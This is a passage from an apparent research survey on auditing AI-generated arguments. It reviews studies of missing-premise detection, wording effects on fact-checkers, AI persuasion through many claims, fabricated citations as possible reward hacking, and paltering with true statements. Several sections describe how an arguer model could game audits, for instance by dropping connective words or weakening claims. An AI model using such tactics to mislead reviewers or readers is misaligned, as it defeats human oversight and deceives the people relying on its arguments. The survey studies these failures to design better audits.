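$$P \wedge D \wedge \neg C$$

is inconsistent, meaning that the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false.

The researchers used two existing datasets, ARCT and ANLI. ARCT contains arguments from debates, such as the claim that comment sections have not failed because they add a lot to an article. ANLI contains small stories with a gap. In one, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning drinking coffee, and the missing link is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The datasets supply a correct linking premise for each item, and the researchers compared these premises with the steps from DeepSeek. The table shows how often the system recognised that the conclusion followed, out of 250 cases where it should have.

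| Premises given to the system | ARCT | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated premise only | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| With the dataset's own linking premise | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| With one generated step | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| With two generated steps | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| With three generated steps | 56.0% | 71.6% |

The generated steps helped a lot, but the datasets' own premises barely helped, which is odd if the system measures how well a premise fills a gap. This is probably because the system depends on similar wording, and DeepSeek, which was given both the premise and the conclusion, used words closer to theirs. The tests also used fixed sets of steps that DeepSeek had written in advance, half meant to support the conclusion and half meant to lead elsewhere, so they don't show how well the system would do if a model could propose any premise.

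The graphs also can't represent verb tenses, which matters for line 7. "Ridership did not rise" and "ridership will not rise" would produce the same formula, so a search could confirm the first sentence from the city's annual reports and the system would accept it as a substitute for P4.

In a later paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told the model whether the premise supported or contradicted the claim, then had it write steps that made this relation explicit. They tested 420 pairs of statements, most linked by support or attack in a collection of short argumentative texts and the rest unrelated. Accuracy rose from 42.6% with no added steps to 55.5% with four, while guessing among the three relations would give about 33%. However, the model wrote no steps for unrelated pairs, so some of the improvement may come from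 the hint about the relation.

In one of their examples, the premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. The model wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, and that these gases pollute the air and damage health, which shows inadequate waste management. The original writer may have meant only that landfills smell. The model built a stronger case than the one in the text because it was instructed to make the claim follow.

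### Reconstructions of the bus argument

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, repeat the standard objection that anyone can make any argument's conclusion follow by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". A logic check will accept the resulting argument every time. The table shows what could happen if a model tried to complete the case for replacing line 7.

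| Added premise | Does the saving follow? | What a search would probably find | Does it expose P4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If P1 to P3 are true, replacing the line saves money | Yes | Nothing useful | No |
| Subsidised taxis always cost less than buses on quiet lines | Yes | Towns where they did | No |
| Ridership has been stable for years | Only if the check ignores tense | The city's annual reports | No |
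| The city will cap subsidised rides at last year's number | Yes | Nothing, since nobody has proposed a cap | No |
| Taxi rides next year will stay below about 109,000 | Yes | Nothing | Yes |

Adding a cap on the rides the city pays for is the charitable way to reconstruct the argument. A sensible city might well set one, and it would guarantee the saving however popular the taxis became. But the arguer never proposed a cap, and residents who were refused a ride in October would find the scheme much worse. If the auditor adds the cap and reports that the argument is complete, it hides P4 by improving the arguer's plan.

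Pastor and Oostdijk reduce this freedom by requiring each reconstruction to fit a recognised pattern of everyday reasoning. In an argument from a goal, for instance, the goal is desirable and the action would achieve it, so people should support the action. This requirement rules out an empty "if the premises, then the conclusion", but it wouldn't necessarily expose P4. An auditor could fit the bus argument to this pattern by writing that saving money is desirable and that replacing the line would save money, and stop there.

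An auditor would do better to look for a case in which P1 to P3 are all true and the city still loses money, rather than asking what would make the conclusion follow. A year with 110,000 taxi rides is such a case. P1 describes last year's bus passengers, so it doesn't rule this out. A solver could find the case instantly if the translation made next year's taxi rides a separate quantity. A language model might also find it if asked how the plan could go wrong.

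### How far readers disagree about missing premises

Tests of political text suggest that competent auditors will often disagree about whether anything is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk collected 1,482 tweets about Covid vaccines and immigration. At least three trained annotators independently judged whether each tweet contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. By majority vote, 30% of the tweets left a premise unstated and 4% left a conclusion unstated.

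The annotators' agreement on whether anything was missing was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When they also had to say which part was missing, agreement ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches of tweets. This variation depended mainly on who annotated the batch, and much less on the tweets' content. An arguer's score on such a test could therefore depend heavily on which auditor judged it.

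Some of the disagreement came from fatigue. Annotators managed an estimated 7.5 tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours a day excruciating. During training, clearer instructions helped raise agreement among three trainees from almost nothing to 0.454. The new instructions required trainees to write out each argument as premises and a conclusion, and defined more precisely which topics counted. Agreement then fell, largely because one trainee's work was inconsistent.

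But other disagreements looked legitimate. One tweet sarcastically asked whether people could "choose" to refuse a vaccine and also choose to travel. One annotator added the unstated conclusion that there is no real choice, while two others thought nothing was missing. Whether something is missing depends on what a reader treats as common sense.

The annotation rules, which were designed to find propaganda, also deliberately excluded some missing premises. A premise counted only if it took a stance on one of the two controversial topics, so neutral assumptions were left out even when the argument needed them. Under a similar rule for transport policy, an annotator might well ignore P4 because it sounds like a neutral statement about passenger numbers, even though it could decide a budget.

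In a follow-up on the same tweets, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained small language models to detect missing parts. The models stalled at about 0.67 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to tweets with and without a missing part and is 1 for a perfect detector. Quadrupling the training data changed the scores by less than two points. The researchers think the limit probably lies in the task, since the annotators disagreed on 37% of the tweets. Larger models might do somewhat better, but no model can match every annotator on tweets where the annotators disagree.

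Their more useful result for an audit is a model that predicts how readers will vote. It matched the other models on macro-F1 and predicted the exact split of the five votes for 24% of tweets, compared with 15% for an ordinary model. An audit could use such predictions to report, for example, that about three in five readers would see a gap, which is more honest than a yes or no.

The detectors relied on visible signs of argument and tended to miss cases where the reader had to infer how two statements were connected. An arguer might therefore avoid detection by putting the passenger count next to the taxi price and leaving out words like "so" and "because". A detector may not recognise this as an argument, even though readers will still do the calculation.

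### Which assumptions an arguer should have to state

An arguer can fairly reply that nobody could state every assumption. The case for taxis depends on the euro lasting the year, the roads staying open and passengers being willing to sit in a car. Any assumption the arguer adds will rest on others, so the list could never be complete. As Pastor and Oostdijk note, people normally leave out what their audience already accepts, because saying it would slow the conversation.

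The same habit can let contested claims through. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006 in which voters mostly let implied claims pass, although pilot versions that stated the same claims openly had met immediate resistance. Exempting everything that speakers usually leave unsaid would therefore be a mistake.

A reasonable rule would require the arguer to discuss any assumption that could plausibly turn out false and would reverse the conclusion if it did. This is close to the test that RAND's planners used for the US Army. Under this rule, the arguer would have to discuss ridership but could leave out the euro.

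Another reason to insist on ridership is that the proposal itself is likely to change it. An arguer that recommends a change should have to say how it expects people to respond, because the reader can't determine that from past figures and may not think to ask.

The arguer shouldn't have to prove the assumption. It could instead state how many taxi rides would cancel the saving. Anyone can check that number from P2 and P3, so an audit that accepts simple arithmetic would pass it.

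Since readers disagree so much, an arguer shouldn't lose marks because a single auditor sees a gap. Several people or models could independently write out the argument and look for ways it could fail. The auditor could then ask the arguer about any gap that more than one of them found, and lower the score only if the arguer didn't answer. In a debate, the opponent could ask the questions.

This would still miss gaps that hardly any reader notices, and a model could learn to rely on them during training. Developers should therefore also test the reviewers on arguments that state their facts side by side without connecting words.

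## Measurements of how wording changes the evidence found

An arguer that states its contested premise can still choose how to word it. Suppose it argues for taxis by writing that ridership "will stay stable, as it has in comparable towns". That wording affects the search query, the ranking of the results and the question the verifier must answer.

The search may find different documents, since a query about stable ridership tends to match pages that mention stable ridership. The verifier may judge the same documents differently, for example by accepting 5% growth as support for "stable" but not for "did not rise". Or the claim may have become weaker. "Ridership has stayed stable in some towns" is easy to support, but it gives the city little reason to expect fewer than 109,000 taxi rides next year.

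Metropolitansky and Larson distinguish finding evidence from reading it when they discuss how much context a claim needs. In their example, a search on a claim about John Smith's view of government regulation might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, even though the original sentence was about something else. The verifier would then reject a claim that the speaker never made in that form.

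In the following studies, researchers deliberately varied the wording or a hint that came with it. The studies show how much wording can affect a fact-checker's results, but none found that an arguer had learned through training to choose favourable wording.

### Searches that start from a slanted draft

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, came closest to isolating the effect of finding different documents. They used HerO, an open fact-checking system in which a language model writes short imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim, which the system then uses to search for real evidence. For 500 real-world claims, they told the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to write drafts that supported the claim, drafts that refuted it, or balanced ones. They left the claims unchanged.

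The drafts made a big difference to what the system found. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two lists of documents by dividing the number in both by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.42 between favourable and unfavourable searches and 0.56 between unfavourable and balanced ones. They say that about half the documents were unique to each perspective, which is slightly too high. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.42 means that they share about 59% of their documents, so about 41% are unique to each.

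The verdicts changed much less. The standard system refuted 334 claims and supported 142. With favourable drafts, it refuted 20 fewer and supported 20 more, a shift of four percentage points. With the other drafts, no category moved by more than 0.8 points. These are net figures, so some changes could have cancelled out. The system labelled one false claim, which linked a politician to hospice fraud, "refuted" after unfavourable or balanced drafts but "conflicting evidence" after favourable ones.

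In the favourable condition, the model refused to write at least one supporting draft for 94 of the 500 claims, such as the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Some of the difference in documents therefore came from using refusals as search queries. An arguer that has already written the claim won't refuse to support it, so the real effect could be larger than four points.

It could also be smaller. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a different fact-checker twice on the same claims, and its accuracy differed by two to five points between runs. Bakke and Heggelund report no repeated runs.

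A four-point shift hardly matters to a city official auditing one argument, but in training even a small bias could matter if it consistently favoured the same wording.

### Search agents given a wrong answer

Some verifiers are agents that write their own queries and decide which results to open. Such an agent starts its search with the arguer's claim as a hypothesis. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when that hypothesis is wrong.

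The experiment used 200 small, generated collections of very short documents about fictional people and events. A typical question was "Who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" Three documents supported the correct author and three supported another person, Maren Corvane. In one condition, the user added "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane" and asked the agent to check. The agent could search or open documents up to eight times before answering.

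The table compares results with and without the wrong hint, in percentage points. "Found" and "opened" refer to documents supporting the correct answer. The last column shows how accuracy changed when the agent had the wrong hint but was also told to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in trials that found contrary evidence | Drop in trials that opened it | Effect of the instruction on accuracy |
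|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 0.0 | none | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | none | none | not tested |
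| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | none | none | not tested |

Three models lost no detectable accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 43.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, lost almost as much, so general ability doesn't explain the pattern.

The models also failed at different stages. Luna mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. With the hint, 79% of its queries contained the wrong candidate's name, up from 14%. The search tool matched keywords, so these queries returned documents about that candidate. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for confirmation or had just copied the name. The difference may not matter much for an audit, since VeriScore also copies the arguer's wording when it uses the claim as its query.

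Qwen3-Next usually had the contrary evidence in its search results but opened it less often. MiniMax usually opened it and still got the answer wrong. When MiniMax had opened contrary evidence, it gave the wrong candidate in 45% of trials with the hint and 23% without it.

Telling agents to look for contrary evidence had mixed results. The instruction helped Luna and Sol find more of it. GLM-5 improved by 30 points although it opened hardly any more such evidence, while MiniMax opened more and became less accurate. Another instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate, helped four models less than the first did and also made MiniMax worse. A developer would have to test such an instruction on the verifier it plans to use.

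These collections were tiny, and the hint came from a user. A model may defer more to a user than to a text it is auditing. But a separate test in the same study suggests that ranking matters too. Xiao and Yu swapped two results on the first page so that the document supporting the wrong candidate came first. This made the wrong answer more common by 8 to 66 points in the nine models with a detectable effect. When the models instead received all the evidence in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. A verifier that reads everything the search returns is probably harder to mislead through ranking than an agent that chooses what to open.

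### Why further searches added little

When wording hides evidence from one search, one response is to search again with different queries. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this on 293 claims, with a 9-billion-parameter model as the judge. They compared a single search with systems that generated follow-up questions. They ran both on small collections, which contained only evidence that human annotators had already selected, and on large ones, which contained the full sources, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages.

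In the small collections, one search gave the judge all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so further searches could add almost nothing. In the full Wikipedia collection, one search missed part of the evidence for 19 of 128 claims. Follow-up searches there completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each dataset.

Part of the reason may be how the program chose passages for the judge. The judge could read at most eight passages, and the program picked them by comparing every candidate with the original claim. A passage found by a better query still had to resemble the claim's wording to reach the judge, and it could displace another passage that the judge needed. One system that planned separate questions changed what the judge read for about four claims in five, but it corrected only 18 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong.

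A more independent agent, which chose its own searches, did no better, even though it used almost nine model calls per claim compared with about one for the single search. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, its accuracy was 1.5 points lower, with an uncertainty range from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher. It also returned the complete evidence for fewer claims.

In the small collections, the single-search system made 62 errors on claims that had evidence. In 56 of them, the judge had all of that evidence, so searching did not cause the error. For one false claim about Labor Day, the judge correctly wrote in its reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict.

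Wording directly affected some of these errors. The system applied an extra check to claims containing reporting words such as "declared" or "according to". This check withheld ten verdicts in the small collections, seven of them correct. It also ran on a claim that a share of revenue "goes to states", because the program treated "states" as a verb. Losing a correct refutation would matter in an audit only if the audit passed every claim that nothing contradicted.

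### When the claim itself has changed

A reworded claim may also pass because it is no longer the same claim. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this using false claims from a standard fact-checking dataset. Language models reworded the claims, and the researchers counted how often a verifier stopped refuting them. They then checked whether the new text still contained the original false claim. The evidence stayed fixed, so the results don't show how rewording affects the search for evidence.

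In the most extreme case, rewording appeared to succeed for 294 of 375 claims (78.40%), but only one (0.27%) both got past the verifier and kept the original claim. Most of the others had weakened the claim or replaced part of it with something true, so the verifier was often right to stop refuting them. The gap was much smaller in some other tests. In one, rewording appeared to succeed for 57.10% of claims and did so without changing the claim for 51.66%, so verifiers do sometimes accept a false claim because of its wording. The automatic check for whether a rewording kept the original claim agreed with human judgments on 87.5% of a sample.

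Someone testing a verifier would count a weakened claim as a failed attempt to fool it, but the same weakening would raise the score of an arguer under audit. For example, "Ridership has stayed stable in some towns" would get a tick, which a busy official might take as support for P4.

A better verifier would not prevent this, because the verifier is right to mark the claim as supported. The audit would have to compare that claim with the one the conclusion depends on.

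### Contested claims with no evidence against them

Even a neutral search can't find evidence that nobody has published. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) showed how common this is by studying how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims. The fact-checkers relied mainly on evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases.

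One of their examples is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. No credible source had reported that vaccine production would spare the sharks, because nobody had a reason to write that. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding its origin, a false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. In 49 of the 75 cases, fact-checkers needed to know what the person making the claim had relied on. False claims also spread most easily when people want answers and credible information is scarce, which is when a search finds little evidence against them.

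P4, a forecast about an untried scheme, has the same problem. The claim about "comparable towns" is easier to check in principle, but a town where demand doubled may never have published its figures. An audit that passes any claim it finds no evidence against will therefore be most lenient on new and local questions, which many policy arguments depend on.

Unlike a fact-checker investigating a rumour, an auditor can ask the arguer for its source. If the arguer names three towns, the auditor can read their reports and check whether "stable ridership" meant the number of rides or something else, such as the number of registered users. If the arguer can't name any, the auditor can mark the comparison as unsupported without proving it false.

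### Restating the claim before searching

One remedy is to reword the claim before the search. *SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for claims that people deliberately worded to be hard to check. The system splits each claim into parts, searches for each part, uses the results to rewrite the parts, and searches again. The verifier still judges the original claim, so the rewriting doesn't change what the audit checks.

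With keyword search and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) as the language model, the share of claims with at least one relevant passage among the top ten results rose from 23.5% to 34.5%, and the share of correct verdicts from 61.5% to 69.0%. With a search that compared meanings instead of words, retrieval improved only from 47.5% to 51.0%.

Much of the gain with keyword search depended on the model seeing the first set of passages. When it rewrote the claims without them, only 26.5% of claims had a relevant passage in the top ten. This is a weakness for an audit, because the arguer's wording determines what the first search finds. The model also sometimes misdirected the search by adding facts from memory, or copied in far too much of the retrieved text.

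Liu and colleagues wanted queries that matched the evidence better, which is a slightly different goal from making them neutral. For the bus argument, a neutral query would be "How did the number of rides change in towns that replaced buses with subsidised taxis?" A page reporting that demand doubled should match this query about as well as one reporting that it stayed flat.

Neutral wording may also help the verifier interpret the evidence it finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions with retrieved documents. The models answered correctly most often when the question leaned towards the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned away from the truth. A neutral question would therefore make the verifier somewhat less accurate on true claims, but it would remove an advantage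 that false claims get from confident wording.

### Searching for the opposite

An auditor can also search for both the claim and its negation. Biswas and Uzuner (2026) tested this in *Contradiction to Consensus* with five language models on four datasets. When the evidence came from Google, accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain across all 20 was 1.7 points. The results were more mixed with Wikipedia and with PubMed, a database of medical research.

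Two details of the method probably limited the gain. The system ranked the combined evidence by similarity to the original claim, so contrary evidence again had to be worded like the claim to rank high. According to the formula in the paper, the system also discarded sentences that both searches had found, though these might be among the most relevant.

Some of the system's negations also didn't contradict the original claim. It turned "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into a statement that 95% is not, which is the same claim. Negating forecasts would need similar care. The opposite of P4 is that ridership will rise, but the city needs to search for cases where it more than doubled.

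Search engines may also respond weakly to a negation. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how search methods scored documents that supported a claim and copies edited to support the opposite. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, a standard keyword method scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two methods that compare meanings did so in only 58% and 56% of pairs, so they barely distinguished a document from its contradiction.

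That test used topics as queries, not negated claims, so it is only indirect evidence about this remedy. If the result also holds for negated claims, a meaning-based search for "ridership will rise" would return much the same pages as one for "ridership will not rise". Searching for the negation would then add little, but the arguer would also gain little from how it worded its claim. With keyword search, the auditor's second query would add more, but the arguer could also steer the results more easily.

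### Evidence the arguer's words cannot steer

A stricter approach is to choose the evidence without looking at the argument. Binary RAR partly does this by using saved pages, but the answer's wording still affects which passages the verifier reads. To prevent this, the auditor would have to show the verifier the same passages for every draft.

The auditor could base its queries on the city's question, whether to replace line 7 with taxis, instead of on the arguer's claims. A separate model that hadn't seen the argument could write queries about what such schemes cost elsewhere and what happened to demand. This might find evidence about ridership even if the arguer never mentioned it, which a search based on the arguer's claims can't be relied on to do. It would work less well for narrow facts such as the €11 taxi fare, for which an ordinary search on the claim works well. None of these studies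 tested such a method on arguments.

*FramingQA* (2026) found that models answered inconsistently when researchers reframed a question but left the factual evidence the same. An auditor could reduce this effect by splitting the verifier's work between two models. One would record how many rides each town reported before and after the change, without seeing the arguer's claim. The other would compare those numbers with the claim.

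Developers could measure whether training had taught an arguer to exploit wording. They would take contested claims from the model before and after training, have people restate them plainly without changing their meaning, and audit each claim in both wordings. If plain wording lowered the trained model's score more than the original model's, the trained model would have learned phrasing that the audit favours. Developers would also need to audit identical text twice, because Pavlíček and colleagues found that their judge changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims when given the same request again.

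## Studies of persuasion and citation when no one checks

An audit that arguers can game might still be better than no audit. Recent persuasion studies show that unchecked models persuade best when they make many factual claims, and that a fair share of those claims are false.

### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In the main conditions, each participant talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts, such as one to tell stories or one to appeal to moral values. GPT-4o then extracted 466,769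 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy. On a sample of messages, the claim counts and accuracy ratings both correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive prompt instructed the model to present a lot of facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than just instructing it to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts the uncertainty range was 0.05 to 0.99. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

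Accuracy mostly fell as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and 62% were accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate.

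The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims. This suggests that an arguer could replace its false claims with true ones and still be almost as persuasive.

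Models can end up making more claims without anyone asking them to. In one test, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would shift opinion. Open models then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

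Newer models may make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt with a newer chatbot and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, though the comparison was not controlled.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had paid time to research them. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54.

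The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 20 claims to 40 adds about as much persuasive effect as going from 5 to 10.

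That figure describes group averages, and single conversations could be much less predictable. The limit changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims, though the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did.

The coached debaters' results are a reason to doubt that the number of claims fully explains persuasiveness. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 54%, from about 3 to 4.6, but didn't make them significantly more persuasive. And with fewer than five claims, they were as persuasive as models that made about 12.

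The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. That would do little to help a city that had to decide about line 7 within the week.

### Whether irrelevant claims persuade

If true claims raise an audit score and a large number of claims persuades people, true filler could do both. The sixteen sentences that get the bus argument past the audit might also impress the official reading it. This is an inference, since neither persuasion study tested filler.

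Both studies counted checkable claims of all kinds, and a model trying to persuade someone presumably makes mostly relevant ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little by itself, a larger number may make it more likely that one of them is the argument a particular person responds to, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Filler such as the colour of the buses would persuade nobody in the first two ways, but it might in the third.

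Raw counts of claims can include a lot besides argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) counted about 35 claims per conversation when models argued about conspiracy theories, but only 12 or 13 were substantive, checkable and relevant to the belief in question. The rest may have contributed nothing, or they may have made the model sound knowledgeable.

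Data on citations come closer to a test. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two AI answers that cited web sources. People preferred answers with more citations. In about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In their model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where zero would mean no relation to the vote. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

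These are correlations, and an irrelevant citation is not quite the same as filler, because the claim may have been relevant to the question even though the cited page had no bearing on the claim. People were also choosing the answer they preferred, which is different from changing their minds.

More expert readers seem to react differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices between AI answers to scientific questions, made by researchers who had access to the cited sources. After accounting for length and content, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Citing a wider variety of sources raised an answer's chance by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 choices, experts also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

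Language models that judged the same answers without seeing the sources differed in how they rated extra citations. One trained as a reward model penalized them much more than the experts did, with a drop of 12.8 points. Another penalized them slightly, and two showed no clear preference. A developer therefore can't assume that every judge rewards many citations.

Whether filler makes an argument more persuasive probably depends on the reader. A city official with no background in transport may respond more like the Search Arena voters than like researchers judging answers in their own field. Researchers could test the effect of filler directly and fairly cheaply by adding true but irrelevant sentences to half the copies of an argument, showing each person one copy, and comparing how far opinions moved. They would also need a version padded to the same length with empty phrases, to separate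 the effect of the added claims from the effect of length.

### Invented sources

An arguer that no one audits can also make up its sources. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) published predictions before putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models. Three were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Developers had post-trained the other nine to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none.

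The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When it asked for at least two academic citations, the share of post-trained models' answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Among base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but they mostly stopped citing anything when asked for citations, so the fall doesn't show that they are careful. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. In a later analysis with three more models, this difference shrank to 41.5 points because one base model fabricated more when asked for citations. The rise among post-trained models barely changed.

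Longer answers have more room for fake citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of those answers, roughly 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations.

Another experiment tested whether an evaluator that never checks sources would favour models that fabricate more. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and whether the author names and the journals or courts looked plausible. It preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. So the preference model was rewarding the number of citations, and there was little sign that realistic-looking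 details affected its preferences. The result shows what a careless reward would favour, but the preference model was built for the experiment, so we can't infer from it what any developer's reward favoured.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven." Plain instruction-following could explain the same results, since a model that has learned to follow instructions but can't look anything up will invent two citations when someone asks for two. The experiment didn't change the reward during training, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

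Two other results weaken the case for reward hacking. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions whose sources exist but are obscure, and it didn't. Most of the increase had already appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers. That stage doesn't use a reward, although someone may have chosen the examples because they looked well sourced. The study covered only open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so it can't show how today's leading models behave.

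### What an audit would catch

An audit that looked up every citation would catch many of the invented ones but would also make mistakes. In Naboulsi's study, checking citations against five databases agreed with a person's labels only 46% of the time. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96% on the same sample, but agreement was about 72% on a later sample with many more fakes. The check's most common mistake was to call a real source fabricated, which would penalise an honest arguer for citing obscure work.

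The audit would also need to open the cited page. If it only searched for its own evidence, an arguer could cite an irrelevant report for a true claim and still pass. The Search Arena votes suggest that readers would like the answer better with that citation than without it.

Readers are bad at spotting false claims, so removing those claims would help them. In the conversations that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

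But without its false claims, the most persuasive setup from 2025 would still make about 15 claims per conversation, more than three times the average number of accurate claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated 0.3 points of persuasion per claim. At that rate, removing six or seven false claims would lower the setup's persuasive effect from 15.9 points to about 14. This is a rough estimate, and the arguer could avoid the loss by replacing the false claims with true ones.

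Costello and colleagues provide the best evidence of how persuasive an argument from true claims can be. They had GPT-4o talk to each participant and argue for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. In a later experiment, they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how far participants' beliefs moved, on a 100-point scale, toward the side the model argued for.

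| Instruction and direction | Claims rated false | Shift in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, for the theory | 22.8% | 11.9 points |
| Standard, against the theory | 4.5% | 12.9 points |
| Only true claims, for the theory | 5.9% | 4.6 points |
| Only true claims, against the theory | 4.0% | 11.0 points |

The instruction made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and did little harm to its arguments against them. This result is encouraging for audits because nearly all the theories were false. Part of the improvement came from conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts.

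When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect, largely through what Costello and colleagues call paltering, or using true statements to mislead. For instance, it could stress suspicious facts or leave out context. The model was instructed rather than trained against an audit, and it still made a few false claims, but such training would encourage paltering at least as much.

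The bus argument, which leaves P4 unsaid, already works this way. An accuracy requirement would probably help less here than it did with conspiracy theories. A model looking for true facts about a faked moon landing soon finds evidence that the landing was real, but it may find nothing about how many people will take the taxis when it looks for true facts about line 7.

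## Debate experiments with checked evidence and trained debaters

In a debate, an opponent could point out P4, the forecast that an audit of the bus argument misses. Researchers have tested whether opponents help judges in this way, and some have trained models to win debates. None of their experiments included an audit of premises. The training runs used mathematics problems or stories that the researchers supplied, so the results show how debaters and judges behave under training, but not how they would treat a list of checked claims.

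### Quotations checked against a story

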